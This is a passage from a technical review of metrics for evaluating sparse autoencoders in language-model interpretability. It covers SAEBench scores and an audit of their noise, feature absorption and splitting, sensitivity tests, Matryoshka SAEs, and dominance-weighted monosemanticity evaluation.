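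Some attributes can't be fully separated. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect score would require the model to place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. A supervised method that SAEBench uses as an upper reference scored 0.87. Huang and colleagues ran their original tests on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, where an SAE scored 0.49 on cities and other entities not used in training. Their best supervised method scored 0.60, and replacing the whole activation scored 0.41. Editing a larger part of the representation generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation.

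### Constraints without a clear causal meaning

The rag-bag constraint is hard to apply to any of these scores. The stray token's concept occurs nowhere else, so researchers can't train and test a probe for it, and no score measures how removing the stray token's latent affects that token. The noisy latent is also unlikely to rank among the top latents for any class. The two dictionaries would usually get the same score, but only because the test data leave out the relevant concepts.

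Size versus quantity makes sense for TPP because its classes can differ in size. It has no obvious counterpart in SCR, where each gender and profession is equally common in the balanced set, or in RAVEL, where every city has a value for every attribute.

A causal score weights an error by its effect, whereas the constraints count tokens. A latent that is weakly active on thousands of wrong tokens would score poorly on BCubed, but removing it might hardly change a probe's accuracy.

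### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin checked TPP, SCR, RAVEL, automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing against his five requirements for a metric. He repeated runs with different seeds, examined scores during training, and tested the metrics on synthetic data with known features.

He first ran every metric five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the seed. If *s* is the standard deviation over these runs, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. This is because the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2*s*, and estimating *s* from only five runs requires a multiplier of 2.78. TPP at *N* = 10 averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the threshold was about 0.04, more than the average score itself. The threshold was 0.031 for SCR at *N* = 10, where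 the average score was 0.174, and only 0.004 for RAVEL. RAVEL's two components were much noisier than their average, with standard deviations of about 0.02 compared with 0.001, because an edit that changes the target more often also disturbs other attributes more often.

For the second test, he trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points in training. At *N* = 50 and above, TPP and SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. At *N* = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. He also trained the four closely related Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier, with three seeds each. At *N* = 10, the variant with the best TPP was different for each seed, as was the variant with the best SCR, although for either metric this would happen 38% of the time by chance. The average rank correlation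 between metrics was 0.44 on the first set of SAEs and 0.08 on the similar variants, so the metrics broadly agreed only when the SAEs were very different.

For the third test, Chanin used each metric to rank 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench*, then compared each ranking with the ranking by MCC, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. He couldn't include RAVEL and automated interpretability because they need real language.

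| Metric | Variation between seeds | During training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.2% to 1.2% | Rises | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Rises | Not tested |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Rises | Not tested |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 39% | Rises for all four SAEs | −0.03 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 2.8% | Falls for all four | 0.60 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 4.4% | Falls for two of four | 0.65 |
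| SCR, *N* = 500 | 6.2% | Falls for all four | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, especially the version with 113 datasets. The correlations in the table are for probes with 16 latents on features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, alone or in combination. But probing becomes saturated, which makes it hard to distinguish good SAEs from better ones. Nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

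As a control, Chanin ran TPP on features that the SAEs were probably too small to represent. TPP's correlation with MCC at *N* = 10 was 0.42 for these features, higher than for the features the SAEs should have learned. This suggests that TPP was measuring something other than how well the SAEs represented the tested features.

On SCR at *N* = 10, the perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The problem in the accountant example may explain this. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the spurious attribute, so removing the other eight or nine can't help and may damage the target. A worse dictionary could use more of the ten removals on parts of the attribute. This explanation would also fit SCR's negative correlation at large *N*, but not TPP's correlation, which rose with *N*.

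### The case for TPP and SCR

The audit's results and those of the 2024 paper can both be true if the scores rise early in training and then slowly fall. In the 2024 paper, both scores rose on average during training. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million. Chanin's estimates of the decline leave out the first 100 million tokens. The decline means that a partly trained SAE can outscore a fully trained one, but it does not necessarily mean that an untrained one can.

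A falling score could also reflect a real defect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one setting, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens lowered SCR at *N* = 20 from 0.229 to −0.061. Loss recovered improved, but absorption increased, lowering the score for avoiding it from 0.886 to 0.782. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that splitting or absorption may explain why SCR tends to fall as dictionaries grow.

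The worst results also come from settings that SAEBench doesn't emphasise. SAEBench warns that patterns which hold from *N* = 5 to *N* = 50 break down at 500. On the synthetic SAEs, SCR's correlation with MCC was positive up to *N* = 20. SCR at these settings also distinguished Chanin's four very different SAEs fairly well, with a spread between them of 3.5 to 3.9 times the noise between checkpoints, compared with 2.6 for RAVEL and 14.2 for squared reconstruction error.

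Causal scores detect the shuffled decoder that probing misses. On the same SAE, shuffling lowered SCR from 0.208 to −0.002, RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004.

These points help SCR more than TPP, but neither is reliable enough to choose between similar SAEs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that both scores reward selective removal, which is easier when fewer latents are alive, so it compares a variational SAE with a reference of similar size. The variational SAE scored 0.082 higher on SCR but 0.085 lower on TPP. Even the 2024 paper recommends the two scores only as additional evidence within a broader set of tests.

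The audit's training test used only one language model, and the four very different SAEs had only one seed each. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC went from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the synthetic data, but each correlation comes from five trained SAEs and a single seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Audits and constraints

Chanin's tests show whether a metric tracks quality across SAEs that people might actually train. Passing them doesn't guarantee that a metric satisfies the constraints, or vice versa.

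Sparse probing with 16 latents did well in the audit, but it gives the same score to one clean latent as to a feature split across 16 latents. The synthetic SAEs had far fewer latents than there were features, which probably left little room for splitting, so this weakness would rarely have affected the ranking. It could matter more when researchers compare large dictionaries. RAVEL also passed the tests that Chanin could run on it, but it ties on completeness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that RAVEL also gives some partly random SAEs scores close to those of trained ones.

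TPP has the opposite problem. At *N* = 1 it correctly ranks the simple pairs described above on homogeneity, completeness and size versus quantity. But at *N* = 2, the smallest setting in the audit, a real SAE scored only 0.005 and the score varied by 19% between seeds. Removing two latents barely affects a probe that can recognise a profession from many different clues.

A metric can change in the right direction but by too little to notice. In the example with five professions, mixing two of them lowers TPP by 0.05. At *N* = 50, Chanin's threshold for comparing two SAEs scored once each is 0.083, so a researcher could easily miss the drop even though TPP satisfies homogeneity in this example. Splitting or merging a few latents in a trained SAE, then scoring it with several seeds, would show whether a metric changes in the right direction and by more than the noise.

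## Measures of split, absorbed and insensitive features

A latent can match its concept on every text that activates it and still be inactive on other texts that contain the concept. Purity, automated interpretability and similar scores start from the activating texts, so they mostly fail to detect this fault. Suppose four tokens start with S, one of them is "short", and the reference list has both "starts with S" and "short". A correct dictionary has a general latent active on all four tokens and a specific latent active on "short". If the specific latent absorbs that token, the general latent is active on only the other three.

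Mean purity is 1 for both dictionaries, because all the tokens that activate a latent share a concept. Extended BCubed, which compares how many latents and how many concepts two tokens share, also gives both a precision of 1, but absorption lowers recall from 1 to 0.59. The other three tokens no longer share a latent with "short", so each has a recall of 3/4. "Short" shares no latent with the other three, and when paired with itself it has one latent for two concepts, so its recall is (1/2)/4, or 1/8. The average is (3 × 3/4 + 1/8)/4 = 0.59.

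A dictionary with no latent for "short" would have a recall of 0.97, so adding the specific latent lowers recall overall here. The loss from absorption depends on the share of tokens absorbed. If the general concept had 100 tokens and lost one, recall would be 0.98.

### Why training rewards absorption

The earlier "short" example compared the sparsity penalty without absorption and with full absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that every step from the first to the second lowers the training loss. As before, *s* and *w* are the perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "short", each of length 1. Their proof uses a family of SAEs in which δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has decoder direction *s*, and the specific latent has *w* + δ*s*. On the token "short", the encoder gives the general latent a strength of 1 − δ and the specific latent a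 strength of 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

Reconstruction is exact for every δ, both for "short" and for other S words, which activate only the general latent. If a share *p* of tokens are "short" and a share *q* are other S words, the average sparsity penalty is *p*(2 − δ) + *q*. The penalty falls as δ rises, so training favours full absorption, where one latent carrying both directions replaces two active ones.

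The proof allows the specific latent's direction to be longer than 1, but the penalty also falls steadily if every direction must have length 1, as in the earlier example. Limiting the number of active latents similarly encourages absorption, because absorption frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature was allowed to vary, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, at 0.22 instead of 1, and switched off once the feature's strength fell to 0.75. Extended BCubed counts a latent as active at any positive strength, so its recall in the four-token example stays at 1 until the general latent switches off completely.

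Dorrell shows more generally that, at an optimum of the standard training objective, no latent is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" latent that is active only when a "dog" latent with a different direction is active therefore cannot occur at an optimum. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, and absorption avoids it by restricting "dog" to the other dogs. The correct dictionary in the four-token example violates the condition, so an SAE trained to an optimum of this objective cannot learn it.

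Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on English web text like that used in training, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The theory covers an idealised SAE with a strength penalty, so other designs may behave differently.

### Counting absorbed words

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with a task whose answers are easy to check, naming the first letter of a word:

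1. Prompt the language model to name a word's first letter, and train a linear probe for each letter on the word's activation.
2. Find the letter's main latents by sparse probing, adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much deleting each latent would weaken the model's preference for the right letter.
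5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0 on the model's output scale.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the linear probe gets right.

The last two steps check that the model uses the absorbed direction. In the SAE with the "short" example, the main "starts with S" latent has an F1 of 0.81. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on a typical S word, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the probe's direction was removed from this latent, deleting the latent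 no longer had a significant effect.

Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. The measured rate is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a word together. The metric also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a variant that doesn't require deleting latents. This variant measures how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, so it captures partial absorption. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

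The 0.03 threshold on F1 gain determines what counts as absorption. Suppose 100 words start with S, the main latent covers 90 of them, and a second latent covers the other ten. Adding the second latent raises F1 from 0.95 to 1, so both count as main latents and the absorption rate is zero. If ten latents instead cover one of those ten words each, each raises F1 by less than 0.01, and the absorption rate is 10%. The absorption rate alone fails completeness when a concept is split into large pieces, because the split dictionary gets the same zero rate as a dictionary with one latent for all 100 words. Chanin and colleagues report such splits separately, as the number of main latents per letter.

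The rate also gives the same score to dictionaries that differ only in homogeneity. If the main latent for S is active on every S word, the rate is the same whether or not that latent is also active on words that start with T. This affects comparisons between SAEs with different L0. SAEs with a high L0 have less absorption, but their first-letter latents are also less precise, so part of their advantage may come from replacing absorption with latents that mix letters.

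### Testing latents on new text

The absorption test needs a labelled task. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) propose a test that works for any latent that activates often enough to provide examples. They show a language model 15 short texts that activate the latent and ask it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They don't give the model a written description of the latent, because descriptions tend to be too general and the score would then depend on the description as well as the latent.

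They applied the test to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts weren't at fault, people looked at 62 that had failed to activate a latent and compared them with the latent's real examples. These raters found 79% of the texts indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for texts that do activate the latent.

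Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs in a second set of smaller SAEs. These averages describe only the more common and simpler latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and latents that often stopped responding when the text around an example was cut. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

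Sensitivity satisfies completeness for arbitrary splits. Suppose a latent is active only on January to June, but the language model, given the latent's examples, writes texts about months in general. If the months are random, half of the texts fail to activate the latent, and it scores 0.5. Merging it with the latent for July to December raises the score to 1. Sensitivity can detect some splits because it is not limited to texts that already activate the latent, contrary to Kim and colleagues' argument that no evaluation of single latents can detect splits.

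If the split follows a distinction that the language model reproduces in the new texts, such as lowercase and uppercase "L", each half scores 1. The split dictionary then ties with the unsplit one, or scores higher if the dictionary's average includes lower scores. Sensitivity also produces a tie on homogeneity, because a latent that mixes Socrates and Los Angeles activates on new texts about either. A latent that is always active has perfect sensitivity, so sensitivity needs to be paired with a measure that penalises mixing.

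In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine why latents in TopK SAEs are unreliable. They measure sensitivity by paraphrasing a text and checking whether the latents active on the original stay active. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of *k*, the number of latents that TopK keeps. For rarer latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Width made almost no difference to sensitivity.

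The cause seems to be that, with a large *k*, the scores around rank *k* are nearly equal, so a small change of wording can push a latent out of the top *k*. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts with little effect on reconstruction. But the gain was only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, and sensitivity fell by 0.8 points on a Gemma model.

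Tian and colleagues found the opposite, with sensitivity rising slightly as more latents were active. The two results may be compatible, because Tian and colleagues tested individual tokens, mostly in other SAE designs, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text. Paraphrasing is also an unfair test for some latents, since a latent for "starts with S" should switch off when "short" becomes "brief".

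### Is splitting an error?

A split may be a finer description, as Chanin and colleagues suggested for lowercase and uppercase "L", yet it counts as damage under the completeness constraint. Someone studying chemistry might prefer a latent for each element to a single latent for all of them.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether any level of detail is the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, in the sense of coverage, they moved latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half that size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents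 made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar latents from the smaller SAE that represented the same information.

One way to test whether an SAE's latents can be divided is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. One meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so latents may contain information that the parts miss. Absorption would also produce the part for words starting with E, since a latent that absorbs a general concept takes on that concept's direction.

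A larger dictionary can also combine concepts instead of dividing them. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for combinations such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, with one active latent per input instead of two. If the nine combinations are equally common and the reference list contains the three colours and three shapes, the larger dictionary has a mean purity of 1 but an extended BCubed recall of 0.10. If the list contains the nine combinations instead, the smaller dictionary has a precision of 0.10.

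Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their experiments cover only two language models. Dorrell's analysis also weakens inferences from a dictionary's latents to the model's own representations. The dictionary's training objective breaks up hierarchies whether or not the model uses them, so finding separate latents for algebra and geometry doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of mathematics. If the model has one, the split dictionary leaves out a concept that matters to the model's computation.

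### Matryoshka SAEs and learned hierarchies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. They divide the latents into nested groups, for example the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to 65,536, and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The training loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

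$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the general latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the token "short", the first group supplies only (1 − δ)*s*, so its squared error is 1 + δ², compared with 1 without absorption. The full dictionary still reconstructs the token exactly, but minimizing the first group's error now pushes δ towards zero.

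Bussmann and colleagues found the expected improvement on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and averaged one main latent per letter instead of three. However, it explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a separate "Lily" latent, and its general latent no longer responded to the name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent but kept the general latent intact.

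The improvement has limits. *HiPACE* (2026) points out that the reported reduction concerns which cases a general latent skips and does not establish whether the dictionary has a latent aligned with the general concept at all. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that latents within a level can still be redundant or combine several concepts. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also falls as they grow.

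*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares six SAE designs on image models. It links two latents as parent and child if the parent is usually active when the child is. It then checks, among other things, whether the child is more specific and whether their activations rise together. Even in an ordinary TopK SAE, about a third of the latents belonged to sensible groups, but nearly all of the hierarchies had only two levels. The deepest hierarchies came from a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. One ran from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs.

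With Matryoshka training, child features switched off their parents less often, but a "soft" form of absorption remained, in which a stronger child weakens the parent. H-SAE builds the hierarchy into its architecture, yet its children were rarely more specific than their parents. These results probably understate the problem, because the method links features that are active together and so can't find a hierarchy that absorption has removed completely.

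### Reference lists with several levels

The reference list determines whether separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" count as an error, and extended BCubed measures the size of that error. For an example with two tokens of each kind, the table gives the extended BCubed F measure of three dictionaries, each scored against a reference list with the general concept "starts with L", one with the two specific concepts, and one with all three.

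| Dictionary | General concept only | Specific concepts only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Two specific latents | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All three latents | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Each dictionary is perfect for one list and flawed for the other two. With the nested list, much of the objection to completeness no longer applies, because adding specific latents to the general one raises the score from 0.86 to 1. Finer detail is not penalized as long as the dictionary keeps the general latent. The two specific latents alone score 0.40 because tokens with different cases share the general concept but no latent.

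A nested list of concepts doesn't determine how to rank two incomplete dictionaries. Extended BCubed ranks the general latent above the pair of specific ones, by 0.86 to 0.40. Best-match F1, averaged over the three concepts, ranks the pair higher, by 0.89 to 0.78, because two concepts get perfect scores instead of one. The constraints don't determine which ranking is right, because a nested list violates the conditions under which homogeneity and completeness apply.

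Someone also has to choose the levels, and these may not match the model's. In one hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues found in an SAE for CLIP, a single "pool" latent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so the shared word probably explains the grouping. Judged against a list based on what the images show, this latent would count as mixed, even if it accurately reflects how CLIP groups them.

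## Criteria derived from a one-to-one mapping of features to concepts

Most of the metrics so far detect only one or two kinds of fault. Zhang and Wang want to use a dictionary for attribution, which means explaining a model's answer by listing the units that contributed to it, and they derive their five criteria from that goal. Such a list doesn't help if the units are ambiguous. In "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", the token "Socrates" is both a name and a term in a logical argument, so we can learn that the token mattered without learning which role the model responded to.

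The criteria require latents and concepts to match one to one. Two mappings express this requirement, one from latents to concepts and one from concepts to latents. A mapping is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output, and surjective if it reaches every element of the target set.

| Mapping | If injective | If surjective |
|---|---|---|
| Units to concepts | No redundant latents | Every concept covered |
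| Concepts to units | One concept per latent | No dead latents |

(They call coverage "completeness".) The fifth criterion, few active latents per input, doesn't come from a one-to-one mapping. A dictionary could match the concepts perfectly and still have thousands of latents active at once, and nobody could read an explanation with thousands of terms. This criterion can conflict with the others. If an input contains 300 concepts from the list, a perfectly matched dictionary must have 300 latents active on it, and a sparser one must omit or combine some of the concepts.

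### A relation instead of two functions

A function gives each input exactly one output. If the mapping from latents to concepts is a function, every latent has exactly one concept, so no latent can be mixed or empty. If the mapping from concepts to latents is a function, every concept has exactly one latent, so no concept can be split or missing. Each function therefore assumes the criteria that the other is supposed to supply. A latent active on both Socrates and Los Angeles has no single value under the latents-to-concepts function, so the framework can't represent the mixed latents it is meant to rule out.

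The argument works if we replace the two functions with a many-to-many relation. Picture a table with a row for each latent and a column for each concept, and a mark wherever a latent represents a concept. The four criteria become conditions on the marks:

- **One concept per latent:** no row has more than one mark.
- **No unused latents:** every row has at least one mark.
- **No redundancy:** no column has more than one mark.
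- **Coverage:** every column has at least one mark.

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. For example, if the Socrates and Los Angeles latent is the only one for either concept, its row has two marks, but the other three conditions hold. Together, the four conditions make the match one to one, so the conclusion still holds. Zhang and Wang come close to this version because their definitions allow a unit to "relate to one or more concepts". The condition on unused latents is stricter than their criterion because it also rules out latents that are active on random tokens, which aren't dead but have no concept.

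Their argument about dictionary size also still holds. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must miss some concepts or mix them, and one with more latents than concepts must have some latents that are unused or share a concept.

Disentangled representation learning, an older field, already uses a table of this kind. It aims to make a network encode the separate factors behind its data, such as the length and width of rectangles, in separate numbers called codes. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor for each factor and fills the table with each code's importance for predicting that factor. It proves that if each code helps predict only one factor, each factor is predicted from only one code, and there are as many codes as factors, then the table has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere.

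*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) uses a function from the values of the factors to the values of the codes. The function is well defined because each rectangle has exactly one set of code values. Injectivity then means only that different rectangles get different code values, which doesn't prevent mixing. If every code blends all the factors, a simple linear predictor may still recover the factors perfectly, although Eastwood and colleagues give an evenly blended representation the worst possible disentanglement score.

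### Which latents should count most

Zhang and Wang use familiar measures for three of the criteria. They measure coverage by reconstruction, dead latents by how often each latent is active, and sparsity by L0. Reconstruction is a weak proxy for coverage, since an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features.

The other two criteria raise a different problem. Monosemanticity is a property of one latent and redundancy of a pair, so a score for the whole dictionary has to combine many small scores. Most metrics take a plain average. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents do a large part of the work. They measure this by a latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input:

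$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

In the median SAE tested, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an average input, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%. A plain average over thousands of latents gives those ten almost no weight, although anyone tracing the model's answers will encounter them constantly.

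Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), therefore scores dominant and rare latents separately:

1. Rank the latents by dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each.
2. Show a language model 20 texts that strongly activate a latent, without the strengths, and ask for a one-sentence explanation.
3. Show the model three new examples, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ask it to rank them using only the explanation.
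4. Repeat this for 20 sets of examples and score the latent by how often the whole order is right.

Guessing would score 17% on the ranking task, which is meant to fix a weakness of yes-or-no tests. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample may contain no activating text, and any explanation that predicts "inactive" will pass. SAEBench's version of automated interpretability always includes activating excerpts, which avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether an explanation separates strong activations from moderate ones. Zhang and Wang compared correct explanations of 80 synthetic latents with explanations that swapped high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

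DAME can still miss mixing. Suppose a latent is about equally strong whenever it is active, and the "low" example doesn't activate it. If the latent is clean and the explanation correct, the judge always finds the low example but has to guess the order of the other two, for a score of 50%. A latent for both Socrates and Los Angeles also gets 50% if the explanation names both. If it names only Socrates, the result depends on the two activating examples:

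| High example | Medium example | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Socrates | 1/2 |
| Socrates | Los Angeles | 1/2 |
| Los Angeles | Socrates | 0 |
| Los Angeles | Los Angeles | 1/6 |

When the four cases are equally likely, the average is 29%. DAME therefore satisfies homogeneity if the explanation leaves out a concept, but gives a tie if the explanation includes them all, as ordinary automated interpretability does. Zhang and Wang tried to prevent long lists of concepts by asking for explanations of at most 15 words, but they averaged about 23. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score shows only that an explanation predicts the latent's behaviour, not how many concepts are behind it.

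### Dominant latents score slightly worse

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on small language models. On average, the judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The judge was less accurate on the dominant quarter in 65% of the SAEs. The table gives the judge's accuracy for each design in percent, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

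| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| Standard | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

The overall gap is only 2.3 points, smaller than many of the differences between designs. It persisted when they compared latents that were active about equally often, and when they used a different language model as explainer or judge. The best support comes from a test that needs no language model. They trained 105 SAEs on activations built from 128 known concepts and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second best. In 71 of the SAEs, this margin was significantly smaller for the dominant latents.

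They suspect that the exceptions, JumpReLU and Gated, had too many active latents for any to be dominant. The median Gated SAE had an L0 of 1,383, more than the number of dimensions in the activation. The synthetic test, where they controlled sparsity, supports this explanation for JumpReLU, since all 15 of its SAEs showed the deficit. But only three of the 15 Gated SAEs did, so a high L0 probably doesn't fully explain the Gated exception.

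They also compared their measures with SAEBench's scores. Scores on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, which should reward dictionaries that separate concepts, mostly tracked reconstruction quality, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.97. An SAE that fails to capture a concept can't be used to edit it, however little its latents mix concepts. A high RAVEL score may therefore depend more on whether the SAE captures the concepts than on whether it mixes them.

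### Redundancy and sharding

Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They compare decoders instead of encoders because the decoder determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. But only 0.2% to 3.8% of the latents in that quarter, depending on the design, had any redundant partner.

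The measure detects duplicates and halves of a split concept that share a direction, both of which reconstruction scores miss. It doesn't detect all splits, because some halves point in different directions. The early and late months in the earlier example, at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), have a similarity of only 0.6.

Zhang and Wang use "sharding" for a form of splitting in which latents have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and are active in different contexts. For example, instead of one latent for colour, an SAE might learn several that each respond to colour only alongside something unrelated, such as gendered language. An explanation of the model's answer would then include that context as well as colour. Every shard is active on some inputs and only one is active at a time, so the number of dead latents and L0 don't reveal the problem.

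Zhang and Wang's main example compares two latents from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for the language model Pythia-160M. One is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoders have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoders only 0.21. In a sample of text, one was active 316 times, the other 57 times, and both together seven times. To test whether the two have the same effect, Zhang and Wang scaled the decoder directions to equal length and added each to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions made the model more likely to produce the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on its output scale, and their effects across prompts had a similarity of 0.94.

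This is good evidence that the two latents do nearly the same thing, but it concerns only one pair and one output word. As with the latents for lowercase and uppercase "L", the pair is a fault only if the reference list has a single entry for both. Here that entry would be determiners, the class of words that includes "the" and "whose". Sharding differs from absorption, where a general latent does not activate on cases that a specific one covers. Among all pairs with similar decoders, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent was active almost only where the other was.

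### Weighting by activation

Besides reporting the quarters separately, Zhang and Wang propose a single score that weights each latent's result by its dominance. Although this makes large latents count for more, it usually satisfies the size-versus-quantity constraint, under which one small error in a large group must lower the score less than many errors in small ones. For example, if one latent has five tokens, four latents have two tokens each, and only one latent is active per token, the large latent has a weight of 5/13 and the small ones 8/13 in total. If a fault lowers a latent's score by a fixed amount, faults in all four small latents lower the overall score 1.6 times as much as a fault in the large one.

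The order can reverse when other latents are also active, because dominance depends on strength as well as frequency. In this example, it reverses if the large latent's share of the activation on its tokens is more than 1.6 times the small latents' share on theirs. The errors in the constraint's own pair are splits, which tie if each piece is as easy to explain as the whole, because the pieces' weights add up to the original's. For the same reason, splitting a dictionary's best latents raises a plain average but not the weighted score.

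Weighting latents by their share of total activation nearly removes rare latents from the score. In the median SAE, about 27% of the latents account for 90% of the total activation, so the other 73% could fall from a perfect score to zero and lower the weighted result by only 0.10.

Disentanglement research ran into this problem earlier. The disentanglement score used by Eastwood and colleagues is

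$$D = \sum_i \rho_i \left(1 - H_K(P_i)\right)$$

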